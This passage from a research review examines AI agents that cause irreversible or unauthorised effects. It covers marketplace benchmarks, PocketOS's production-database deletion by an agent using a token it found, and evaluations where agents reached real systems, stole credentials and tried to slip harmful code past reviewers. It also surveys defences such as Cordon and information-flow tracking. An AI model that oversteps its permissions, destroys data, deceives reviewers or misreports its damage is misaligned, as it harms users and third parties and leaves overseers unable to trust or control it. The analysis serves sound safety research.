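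The simulation doesn't include what people would do when they received the goods. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues ran a second calculation in which buyers who inspected a missing or overstated item always noticed the problem and refused to buy. Under ordinary instructions, this strict inspection cancels 137 of the 141 bad sales, so most of these buyers would waste a trip instead of losing a payment. It also removes most of the reward for cheating. In the platform's records, instructions to deceive raise average weekly earnings per agent from $20 to $33, but with strict inspection the rise is only from $17.65 to $18.18. Real buyers would fall between these two cases, and neither calculation covers disputes, refunds or bans on sellers.

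Magentic Marketplace is also a simulated market, with invented restaurants and building contractors. Bansal and colleagues gave agents a REST interface, so they act by sending ordinary web requests, as they would to a real shop's API. The interface has only three addresses, one each for registering, finding out which actions exist and carrying out an action. The researchers could therefore add a new action, such as a refund, without rebuilding the agents.

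The study measured how well the purchases served customers and didn't report a rate of unauthorised or harmful sales. The best models came close to the ideal result, but only when the search function worked perfectly, and they did much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. When a customer's agent accepts a poor first offer, the order is valid and the payment succeeds, so a permissions check wouldn't detect a problem. Each trade in this market is independent of the others, so the test can't show an agent promising the same item twice over several days.

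### Trials with real goods and money

Anthropic has let its Claude models run shops and trade on people's behalf. *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026), a blog post, describes the first trial, published in June 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, which lost money. The model could search the web, message staff on Slack, and ask a partner company for more stock.

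A larger kiosk at the *Wall Street Journal* also failed. Tangermann's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money* reports that Claude started with $1,000 and spent some of it on a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and that such purchases ruined the business. These were committed effects because suppliers had delivered the goods and taken the money. The fish probably could not be returned, though a supplier might have taken back the console.

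According to NDTV, Claude agents traded in December 2025 for 69 Anthropic employees, each of whom had a $100 budget. Anthropic's *Project Deal* explains that the agents posted items, made offers and closed deals in a Slack channel without asking the employees to approve anything. The company ran four versions of the market at the same time, but employees exchanged goods based on only one. An agreement to hand over a bicycle, for example, would have obliged someone to do so only if it was made in that version.

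These trials show that agents can make binding purchases with little supervision, and that some of those purchases are bad. They don't provide a harm rate, because two shops are too few and a shop can lose money through many small decisions, none of which is a forbidden effect. Project Deal had more trades, but it didn't check the agents' conduct against records of what each trader owned and had promised, as Wang and colleagues point out in their comparison of market studies. The traders were also coworkers with small budgets, who had less reason to cheat one another than strangers would.

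### Do newer models do better?

Ranking these systems by their headline rates makes little sense because the tests count different things and don't give agents the same opportunities to cause harm. Every ClashBench run contains a conflict. In the τ²-bench study, 11.1% of episodes without a gate ended in a premature commitment, but many episodes without a gate offered no occasion for one. BazaarBench counts deals, and InfraBench's audit counts commands. Models can still be compared within a test, and some tests include several generations of models.

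Newer models are better at repairs. With Claude Code as the agent software, the average InfraBench score was 52.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 89.2% for Claude Fable 5. All 18 combinations still left cleanup unfinished in at least one attempt. The destructive file commands came from Gemini 3.6 Flash and Grok 4.5. Grok 4.5 had the second-highest average score, so a high score doesn't rule out dangerous shortcuts.

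On ClashBench, the direction depends on the developer:

| Model and agent software | Finished its task and broke the other | Interfered deliberately |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 53.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 45.9% | 58.7% |
| GLM-4.7, Claude Code | 33.0% | 52.5% |
| GLM-5.2, Claude Code | 38.3% | 44.0% |
| GLM-5.3, Claude Code | 47.3% | 56.6% |

The newer GPT model did less harm than the older one, but the GLM models, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did more with each release. The GLM increase may be partly because newer models are more capable. A run counts in the first column only if the agent also finishes its own task, so an agent that breaks the other task but fails at its own isn't counted. Deliberate interference is counted whether or not the agent finishes its task, and on that measure the GLM models show no steady trend. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate in the first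 column, at 25.2%, but Xie and colleagues tested no earlier Claude model to compare it with.

BazaarBench tests carefulness separately from willingness to cheat. When told to deceive, GPT-5.5 completed bad sales in 16.2% of deals, compared with 55.5% for GPT-5.4. Under ordinary instructions, the rates were 13.1% and 13.9%. The newer model seems much better at refusing a dishonest request, but hardly better at keeping track of what it has already promised.

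The SREGym and MCPHunt results are harder to update. Developers have since released successors to all three models in SREGym and to most of those in MCPHunt, including GPT-5.4 and MiniMax-M2.7. Better repair skills would probably raise the SREGym scores. It is less clear whether newer models leak secrets less often, because GPT-5.4 carried secrets across about as often as the older GPT-5.2.

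## What have agents changed in real systems without anyone intending it?

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and customer records for car-rental firms. This was not a test, and the data belonged to paying customers. It is one of the better-documented cases because both the founder of PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, published accounts.

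### One call to Railway

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, says the agent was the programming tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it encountered a credential mismatch. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files. It searched for a token that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and he says he didn't know it could also delete storage.

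The agent then sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` call with the volume's identifier. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume at once. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The volume contained the production database, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place, so PocketOS lost those too. The newest copy the company could still restore was three months old.

The next morning, people came to collect their rental cars and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of his newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

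Reports disagree about the date of the deletion. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. Crane places the deletion on a Friday, the day after a post Railway made on 23 April, which makes it 24 April. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* also gives 24 April.

Reports also differ on what PocketOS got back, mostly because they describe different days. Crane wrote his account on the Saturday, more than 30 hours after the deletion, when he had only the three-month-old backup. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes his post of 27 April, which relays a message from Railway's chief executive that the data had been recovered. The recovery was apparently complete. ChatAI claims that restoring the business took 30 hours, but that figure is probably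 how long Crane had been waiting when he wrote his account.

### Who could undo the deletion

Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, matches Crane's on the token and the single call, and also explains why the call was so destructive. When a person deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the company waited 48 hours before committing the deletion and destroying the data, and the person could cancel in that time. But if a program requested the deletion through the API, Railway committed it immediately and offered no undo.

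Railway also keeps "disaster backups" of its customers' data at another site, in case hardware fails or a data centre is lost. Neither the agent nor Crane could reach these. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes and restored what he had, but he could not recover the missing three months himself. Their recovery depended on what Railway had kept and whether its staff could restore it. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, the deletion was hard to recover but not irreversible, though Crane could not have known that over the weekend. He could have kept control of the recovery by storing a recent copy with another company.

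Railway has since changed its API so that customers can undo any deletion within 48 hours, and it now also delays the deletion of backups. These changes would have been enough for PocketOS, which noticed the deletion almost at once, but they wouldn't help a customer who noticed on the third day.

Crane writes that all Railway tokens have full permissions. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or project, but admits that the process for creating tokens didn't make this choice obvious. He also recommends Railway's MCP server, claiming that its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". That claim is too strong, because the PocketOS agent called the API directly with a token it found on disk, and a safer set of tools doesn't stop an agent from using such a token.

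The new safeguard also covers only some deletions. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a customer called sungkhum asked on Railway's forum what had changed and was told that volume deletions now had a two-day grace period. Another customer later dropped a schema, a group of tables, inside a production database and asked Railway for the same kind of rescue in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. Railway replied that the two situations were very different. Deleting a volume is an event in Railway's own infrastructure, and Railway keeps a snapshot for it. A command sent to the database destroys data but leaves the volume in place, so Railway has no volume deletion to delay.

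*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) compares PocketOS with two earlier cases. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted an application's production database during a freeze on changes, and Replit's rollback restored it. In February 2026, a coding agent at DataTalks.Club ran a command that removes infrastructure, using an outdated record of what existed. The command deleted the production database on Amazon's cloud and its automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff restored the data a day later from a snapshot they held internally. In all three cases, Kaya and colleagues write, the data "was saved by a layer the agent could not reach".

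Recovering the production database at DataTalks.Club seems to have left Alexey Grigorev with a higher AWS bill. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites his account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*.

Three famous cases in which the data was recovered don't show that providers can usually recover it. Kaya and colleagues also ran an experiment in which small open-weight models worked on databases that contained hazards. With default settings, the agents caused no permanent loss of protected rows in 432 trials on Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it drops a table. They caused such losses in 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite. The gap is partly due to the test's design, since the researchers had cleared a MySQL log that might have been used to rebuild the data. More than half of the losses in the study affected only a backup copy. A good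 way to undo deletions helps a great deal, but the choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of database, with loss rates from 3.0% to 16.8% across models.

The experiment also reproduced the PocketOS agent's use of a credential it had found. The researchers restricted the agents' permissions and left an administrator's credential in a table. Agents used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused a request. One small model, Qwen3.5-9B, used the credential in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it. The researchers made these counts after seeing the results, so they are exploratory.

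### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent for its reasons. The agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane treats this answer as an admission, and many headlines presented it as one.

The agent's explanation is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. A language model composes such an answer afterwards from the text in its context, which by then included the deletion and an angry user's question. It was likely to apologize and say it had guessed, whether or not it had. The explanation may still be true, and part of it is easy to check, such as whether staging and production shared the volume. To check the rest, an investigator would want the text the agent produced before the call, and even that might not reveal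 the whole cause. The request is much better evidence of what the agent did, and Crane and Railway quote the same one.

Agents can also be wrong about the consequences of their actions. The Replit agent told its user that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked. In Kaya and colleagues' experiment, agents left no usable report in at least 20% of the trials in which they did damage, mostly because they ran out of turns before they could write one. In at least 4% of the reports they did write, the agents missed or denied the change.

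### Deletions with no other copy

In a case from September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that the coding agent Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files. No provider held a copy. He later removed the post, so the evidence is press accounts of one person's story.

According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of its 11 repair jobs went well. The last involved rebuilding a test copy that contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that look ordinary but lead to files stored elsewhere, in this case the originals. A second TechRadar article, *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, reports that the agent wrote its own cleanup script, which protected the junctions themselves but not the folders below them. The script removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds, of which it should have removed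 only about 7,300.

The script also destroyed the earlier versions of files that the version-control program Git had stored. Git could still list thousands of file names but couldn't recover their contents. The developer admitted that he hadn't been using GitHub properly; a remote copy there would have survived. Unless recovery software saved something, the loss was final because he had no second copy. The agent promptly and honestly told him that it had broken something, but too late to help.

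Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* is even weaker evidence. The outlet reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season and months of editing, but it qualifies the claim with "reportedly". The story needs confirmation from somebody involved before it can be given much weight.

### Security tests that reached outsiders

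Two organisations disclosed in 2026 that agents in their security tests had acted on real systems belonging to outsiders.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents were supposed to attack a simulated network, but AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

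In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive its code reviewers. A reviewer rejected the code, and AISI's investigation found no resulting harm. The agents still left material on GitHub that AISI and GitHub had to remove, and real people had to deal with their messages.

The 19 actions weren't independent. Most belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused things an earlier one had left online. A faulty prompt also led agents in some runs to believe they couldn't solve the task within its limits, although others overstepped those limits even with correct instructions. The figure of 10 in 122 therefore can't be applied to other settings, and AISI writes that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

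Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. The prompt stated that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the connection open. Anthropic reviewed the runs after OpenAI disclosed in July that its own models had broken out of a test and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

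In four of the six runs, a model took credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, a model published a harmful software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before the package registry's own security system removed it. The affected companies can replace stolen credentials but can't undo the disclosure.

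The models were doing their assigned exercise, usually mistaking real systems for part of it, and Anthropic found no sign that they were pursuing goals of their own. When signs appeared that the targets were real, the oldest of the three models continued, the second concluded that it was still in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into this comparison because the incidents also differed in other ways.

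AISI's monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, and AISI contained the incident within about an hour. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, but the company didn't find them until late July. It had possessed the transcripts all along, but these records were of limited use until someone read them. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

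Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the rate among runs with a working internet connection may be much higher. Anthropic counted every run in which Claude *could* have obtained internet access, and it doesn't say how many had a working connection. Both disclosures come from the organisations that made the mistakes, though each has said it plans an outside review by the evaluation group METR.

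### Agents that hire people

An agent can also affect the physical world by paying someone to act. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets software post tasks and book workers through its API or an MCP server. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded all 303 listings that were public on 20 February. Of these, 204 came through the website, 52 through an API key and 47 through the MCP server.

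The 99 listings from the last two channels didn't all come from agents, because people can use an API key too. Some look automated. One MCP account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds, and another system asked workers to send their results to an address on the poster's computer, where a program could collect them. The count leaves out any automated posts made through a web browser.

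The researchers sorted the listings they considered abusive into six categories:

| Category | Listings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | Create email accounts in bulk |
| Standing in for someone else | 4 | Attend job interviews under another person's profile |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | Phone a public library to check its opening hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Follow an account for $1 |
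| Help with login codes | 1 | Assist with one-time passwords |
| Referral fraud | 5 | Register with a crypto exchange through a referral link |

Some of this is plainly fraud, but phoning a library isn't obviously abuse. In most cases it is unclear whether an agent chose the task or a person told it what to post. An account named "Cursor Agent" posted seven software and design tasks, possibly without the developer's knowledge. This is the best candidate for an unintended action, though Mehta and Deshkumar can't rule out that a person was behind it.

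The paper's numbers are inconsistent. The categories add up to 35 listings, but the paper counts 51 abusive ones in a later test of screening rules. According to the text, 295 of the 303 listings were at least partly filled, but 168 were still open and a table gives the share of filled places as 0.8%. The 295 is probably the number of workers hired, out of 12,049 places. That would be 2.4%, which still doesn't match the table, but either way hardly any of the advertised places were filled.

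A public listing is a committed side effect, but the more important effect occurs when a worker does the task, which can happen before anyone is hired. One researcher applied for a task to follow an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof. The requester never accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no hired worker. The researchers take this as a sign that this kind of exploitation is widespread, though some requesters may have closed listings they no longer needed.

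In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined a larger sample from 31 May, with 779 eligible listings. Almost half required some action in the physical world. Only 72 labelled the requester as an agent or bot, and these came from 20 displayed names. These 72 listings required physical action, proof of location or repeated checks more often than listings labelled as human (75.0% against 55.3%), but YeckehZaare chose this comparison after seeing the data.

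The labels aren't reliable either. In the February data, 300 of the 303 listings had the label "human", including every one that came through the API or the MCP server. More than half of the eligible listings in May had already been cancelled, and neither study followed the tasks to see what workers did. The two studies show that software can request physical work from strangers at low cost, but not how often an agent has caused a person to do something nobody wanted.

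### From cases to numbers

Several groups have collected incidents like these. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, a company that sells AI security products, reports 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. It is unclear how Cyera chose the cases, so the count shows little more than that many such stories exist.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) uses a selection that others can check. The researchers began with 3,754 records in two public repositories and retrieved 979 that might involve agents. They removed 29 duplicates and excluded 255 that didn't meet their criteria, which left 695. However, the repositories contain only incidents that somebody made public.

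In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) explain why such collections can't provide failure rates. Their registry has 487 records, including 92 failures without an attacker. Real harm occurred in 87 of those 92 (95%), but people seldom report a deletion that a gate stopped, so the registry can't show how often agents' mistakes do harm. The overall figures also depend on who publishes. Among the records in which a generative AI system acted, 24% involved real harm, but the share rises to 40% without the ten largest sources. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could influence what they collect, though their conclusion here is modest.

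The registry also can't show how many of the effects were irreversible, because the sources contain too little information about reversibility. Reversibility can also be hard to judge at the time. Anyone classifying the PocketOS data loss on the Saturday would have called it permanent, but the data was back by Monday.

One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure is possible, and a detailed account can also show how it happens. PocketOS and Railway together traced how a mismatched credential led to a deleted volume, and Railway fixed part of the problem. Neither a single case nor a registry can give a failure rate, because nobody has counted how many times such a failure could have happened.

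Incidents are useful for finding gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 prompt-injection test cases. Every test case involves an attacker, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a production database while trying to fix a credential.

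## Why can steps that each look safe add up to an irreversible change?

The PocketOS agent caused its damage with one call, and a gate that blocked volume deletions would have stopped it. Other irreversible changes take several calls, each of which would pass a reasonable check. This can happen even when a single agent is working on one task as well as it can.

### Scaling down a database, then tidying up

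A company asks an agent to cut the cost of its Kubernetes cluster. The agent finds a reporting database that has had no queries for two weeks and scales it from one Pod to zero to free processor time and memory. Later in the same run, it looks for unused storage, finds a volume claim that no Pod uses, and deletes it. When the finance team needs the database for its accounts at the end of the month, the data is gone.

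With ordinary settings, the scale-down is reversible. Databases on Kubernetes often run in a StatefulSet, an object that gives each Pod a fixed name and its own volume claim. According to Kubernetes' *StatefulSets*, scaling down removes Pods but not their volumes, because keeping data safe generally matters more than cleaning up automatically. Setting the number of Pods back to one restarts the database on its old disk. An administrator can set Kubernetes to delete the claims too, and the scale-down alone could then destroy the data, but the default is to keep them, according to Kubernetes' *KEP-1847*, the design document for this setting.

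Deleting the claim looks just as harmless. Kubernetes postpones deleting a claim only while a Pod object that uses it exists. The agent's own scale-down removed the only such Pod, so the claim is no longer protected. If the volume has the Delete reclaim policy, Kubernetes now removes the disk along with the claim.

After that, reversing the scale-down doesn't bring the data back. A StatefulSet creates its claims from a template, so if someone sets the number of Pods back to one, Kubernetes creates a new claim, normally with an empty disk, and the database may start without an error.

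The data is also lost if the agent deletes the claim before the agent scales down, because the deletion is only postponed until the Pod is gone. Oracle's *Deleting a Persistent Volume* tells administrators to delete all the Pods that use a claim before deleting the claim itself. The agent in the example unintentionally followed this recommended procedure.

A recent addition to Kubernetes could make this mistake more tempting. Kubernetes' *KEP-5541* (2026) describes an "Unused" condition that marks claims no active Pod refers to, to help administrators find storage they might delete to save money. The condition was experimental in version 1.36 and was planned to be on by default in 1.37. It depends only on Pods, so a database scaled to zero has an "Unused" claim even if the company still needs the data. Scaling to zero is also becoming more common. Kubernetes (2026) announced in August that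 autoscalers in version 1.37 can reduce some idle workloads to zero without an administrator first enabling the feature.

The same condition has a timestamp that could prevent the mistake. In the example, it would show that the claim became unused only a few minutes ago, during the agent's own run. A gate could block an agent from deleting a claim until it has been unused for, for example, 30 days. Errors in the timestamp should only delay deletion, because the reported unused period can be shorter than the real one but should never be longer. However, Kubernetes itself doesn't act on the condition, and the gate would still let an agent delete the claim for a database that the company uses once a year.

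### Two histories that look the same

A gate could block the deletion of any claim whose disk would be deleted with it. That would have saved the database, but it would also stop the agent from deleting storage left behind by applications the company removed long ago, which is a sensible way to cut costs. If the gate receives only the delete request and a list of running Pods, it has the same information in both cases.

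Chen and colleagues describe this problem in general terms in their paper on Cordon. They treat a run as a history *H*, a sequence of events such as observations, decisions, tool calls, approvals and effects. One event depends on another if information or state from the earlier event influenced the later one, for instance by shaping its content, its destination or the decision to carry it out. The dependency set of a side effect *s* is

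Dep<sub>*H*</sub>(*s*) = {every event in *H* that influenced *s*, directly or through other events}.

The dependency set for the lost disk includes the scale-down, because the scale-down removed the Pod, and the Pod's absence led the agent to delete the claim. Chen and colleagues call an effect cross-step when the decision to allow it depends on evidence spread across the dependency set, so that neither the effect nor any single earlier event is enough to decide.

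Any defence *M* receives only part of the history, written π<sub>*M*</sub>(*H*). A harmful history *H* and a safe history *H*′ are indistinguishable to *M* if

π<sub>*M*</sub>(*H*) = π<sub>*M*</sub>(*H*′).

In that case, Chen and colleagues conclude, *M* can't reliably decide whether the effect should commit. They don't write out a proof, but it is short. The defence's decision depends only on the information it receives. If both histories give it the same information, it makes the same decision for both, so it either commits the harmful effect or blocks the safe one.

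Choosing at random doesn't help. If the defence allows the effect with probability *p*, it commits the harmful effect with probability *p* and blocks the safe one with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates always add up to 1. A more capable model has the same problem if it gets the same information.

This argument is correct, but it applies only to defences for which such a pair of histories exists. More information can allow a defence to tell the two histories apart. In the cost-cutting example, a gate that also looked up StatefulSets would find one whose template matches the claim, which suggests that somebody may want the data. This check would need only the cluster's current state, not a record of what the agent had done.

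A defence can also check calls one at a time and still take earlier calls into account. *ToolSafe* (2026) describes a guard model that runs before each tool call and receives the user's request, the interaction history and the proposed call. It assesses whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to a third-party attack, and whether the call is safe. A guard like this could detect that the agent had scaled down the database ten minutes earlier, if it connected that step to the claim.

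### A log, a summary and a message

Chen and colleagues describe an agent that has to diagnose an outage. It reads application logs that happen to contain an API key, runs commands to summarise the failures, writes a note about the repair, and prepares a Slack message for the on-call engineers. Each step is a normal part of the job, but together they could copy the key from the log into the summary and then into the message.

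Common defences each examine a different part of this run:

| Defence | What it examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt defence | Instructions and text before the agent acts | The contents of a log the agent hasn't read yet |
| Tool-call gate or human approval | One proposed call and its arguments | Where the content of the message came from |
| Sandbox | What commands do to files and the network | Which results may leave the sandbox |
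| Output filter | The text that is about to leave | A key that the agent has encoded or spread over several messages |
| Later review | The record of the whole run | Little, but the message has already gone out |

A defence that acts later in a run has more evidence, because more of the run has happened, but by then it may be too late to prevent the harm.

Cordon records the path from the log to the summary to the message. Because the log contains a secret, the runtime treats the summary as derived from a secret, even if the key no longer appears there. The agent can send the message only if it is authorized to send such material to that Slack channel.

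This would catch a disguised key, but it could also hold up a summary whose only content is that a disk was full. If a team's logs often contain keys by accident, someone would have to approve many harmless messages. The team could avoid this by authorising the channel for everything derived from the logs, but then the key could get through too.

### Prepare, validate, then commit or abort

Cordon treats a whole task as one transaction, which can span several model turns and include retries. The transaction has three phases.

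During preparation, the agent works much as usual, but its effects don't reach the outside world. Changes to local files go into what Chen and colleagues call shadow state, a private version of the workspace, so the agent can read its own edits while the real files stay unchanged. Messages and other external actions go into an effect outbox. Each entry contains the destination, references to the content and its origins, the approval status, and an idempotency key to prevent duplicates. The runtime also gives every tool result an identifier and links the result to any later step that uses it.

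In the validation phase, the runtime checks the links, file changes, waiting effects and the agent's authority together against nine general rules. For example, no path may lead from a secret to an unauthorised destination, and untrusted input can justify a sensitive change only if the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy allow it. A person's approval covers only one object, one action, one destination and a limited period, so approving one Slack message doesn't approve the next.

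If the transaction passes, the runtime copies the approved changes into the real workspace and releases the approved messages. Otherwise the transaction aborts, and the runtime discards the private changes and cancels the messages. If the runtime crashes while a command is running and cannot determine how far the command got, it leaves the transaction for a person to review.

Chen and colleagues didn't test Cordon on a Kubernetes cluster, and it isn't obvious how it would handle the reporting database. It would presumably hold back the scale-down as an external effect. The Pod would then still be running when the agent looked for unused claims, so the agent might never find the database's claim. If the runtime instead showed the agent a simulated cluster with the scale-down already done, both changes would end up in the outbox, where the runtime could check them together. It would still need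 a rule for recognising that the two changes together destroy a disk. None of the nine general rules mentions disks, so somebody would have to think of this case and write a policy for it.

The steps can also fall in different tasks, and in Cordon each new task starts a new transaction. If a user asks for lower computing costs on Monday and a storage clean-up on Thursday, the scale-down and the deletion belong to different transactions. The scale-down has already committed by Thursday, and a check of the second transaction alone wouldn't include it.

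### The test on 45 risky workflows

To test the runtime, Chen and colleagues built it into a commercial agent product running the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They wrote 45 workflows, each of which contained a risk, in areas such as coding, office work and customer support. There were five kinds of risk:

- writing to a sensitive file
- running a command that writes to a sensitive file
- sending out a secret from earlier in the session
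- running a command that sends out something derived from a secret
- deleting a large number of files

They combined each kind with nine categories of existing defences, such as prompt guards, sandboxes and output filters. For each category, they wrote an adapter, a program that imitates the decision process of such defences.

Without any defence, the agent committed a forbidden effect in all 45 workflows. The adapters stopped 14 before the commit, detected five only afterwards and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45.

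In one workflow, an agent investigating a checkout problem read a setup note and ran a routine-looking helper command. Cordon ran the command in its private workspace, found that it added data to a configuration file for SSH, a program for logging in to other machines, and blocked the change. In another workflow, a clean-up command deleted files inside a folder where the agent was allowed to work, so a sandbox would have permitted it. Cordon collected the deletions first, found more than its policy allowed, and discarded them.

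Neither of these cases depends much on a chain of steps. Running the command in a private copy and looking at the result exposed the harm. The two kinds of risk that involve secrets are a better test of whether tracking a chain is useful, but they make up only 18 of the 45 workflows.

The comparison also favours Cordon, because the same people designed the runtime, the workflows and the adapters. An adapter may be weaker than the product it imitates, and the workflows may suit Cordon's rules. Each workflow was paired with only one adapter. A company that combines approval, a sandbox and an output filter might stop more than 14, since one defence could catch what another misses.

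Every workflow in this test was harmful, so a runtime that refused everything would also have stopped all 45. The indistinguishability argument concerns pairs of histories, one harmful and one safe, that look alike to a defence. A convincing test would include both, such as one message that contains a disguised key and another that summarises the same log without the key.

Chen and colleagues checked whether Cordon interferes with ordinary work, using parts of two standard benchmarks. With Cordon, the agent's score rose from 87.5% to 90.0% on τ-bench (an earlier version of the customer-service tests that Kang and colleagues used) and stayed at 100% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a command line. They consider the difference on τ-bench too small to matter. These results show that Cordon doesn't disrupt most routine tasks. But the benchmarks weren't designed to include safe tasks that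 closely resemble leaks, where false alarms are most likely.

Some stops may also depend on a person. The researchers ran the same 45 workflows with three ways of answering approval requests. When every request was approved, there were 45 requests, and the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6. When risky requests were rejected, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because many runs ended early. Someone can refuse an effect that is stopped before it commits, but a tired engineer who approves everything could still let it through.

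The evidence for undoing local changes is stronger. In 15 trials based on five scripted mistakes, Cordon restored the files every time and the task could continue. A standard Git restore command left a median of 73 differences, mainly because it ignores files that Git doesn't track, and the task couldn't continue in any of the trials. A more thorough Git clean-up worked in 12 of the 15 trials and failed when the mistake had changed a file's permissions.

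### Can anyone track influence through a model?

The most serious objection to Cordon concerns the links between results. Security engineers have long used information-flow control, which attaches labels such as "secret" to data and follows them through a program. If a program adds a secret number to a public one, the sum is also labeled "secret". A language model has no comparable line of code showing which inputs produced an output. It processes the log, the user's request and perhaps ten other documents together, and any of them may affect any word it writes. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls working out labels for a model's output an open challenge.

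The cautious solution is to give the model's output every label attached to anything the model has read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) does this in a system called FIDES, and says the method is "sound but may be overly conservative". Once the agent has read a log containing a key, even a message about moving a meeting counts as derived from a secret. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion, because soon every piece of data has every label and the labels are no longer useful for making decisions. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), it can make agents unusable unless there are safe, automatic rules for removing labels.

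One way to be more precise is to give the model a placeholder instead of the data, which it can pass to a tool without reading the contents. This works when an agent only has to move a file, but not when it has to summarise one. Siddiqui and colleagues instead estimate which messages influenced a response, then have the model rewrite the response from those messages alone. The new response needs only those messages' labels, and its quality is reportedly about the same.

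Estimates of influence can be wrong in both directions. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares FIDES with the paper's own system, NeuroTaint, on 400 scenarios. These are the results for three groups of them:

| Scenarios | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Data influenced the agent's choices indirectly (40) | Missed 3 | Missed 23 |
| Data had no influence on the action (140) | 1 false alarm | 94 false alarms |
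| No real influence, but several sources covered similar topics (14) | 14 false alarms | 9 false alarms |

A method that labels everything should miss very little, so the 23 misses may have more to do with how the test applied FIDES than with FIDES itself. NeuroTaint did much better in the two larger groups but got every case wrong in the smallest, apparently because it counted a shared topic as influence.

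Chen and colleagues answer that Cordon records identifiers for results and the links between them while the task runs, so it doesn't rely on the model to explain itself, and a later paraphrase doesn't erase the connection. They use the links as evidence for deciding whether to commit. They say Cordon "does not prove full noninterference", which would be a guarantee that secrets have no effect on what outsiders can observe.

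This is a reasonable answer for links that pass through tools. If a command takes the log as input and produces the summary, the runtime can record the link exactly. The answer is less convincing when the model reads the log and writes the Slack message itself. Chen and colleagues say the runtime adds a link when a later step uses a result, but they don't explain how it determines which results in its context the model used. Linking them all will cause many false alarms, and linking only some may miss a leak. The 45 workflows can't show how many false alarms there would be.

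Tracking which private records an agent has encountered can be better than filtering its outgoing text alone, even if the tracking is imprecise. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system that keeps a cautious list of these records. When the agent tries to send something to a recipient whose status is unclear, a checker receives the listed records together with the outgoing text. It can then look for paraphrases or coded references, which a filter without the records could not recognise. The tracking only has to find records that might matter, because the checker decides whether the message reveals them, though the checker can be wrong.

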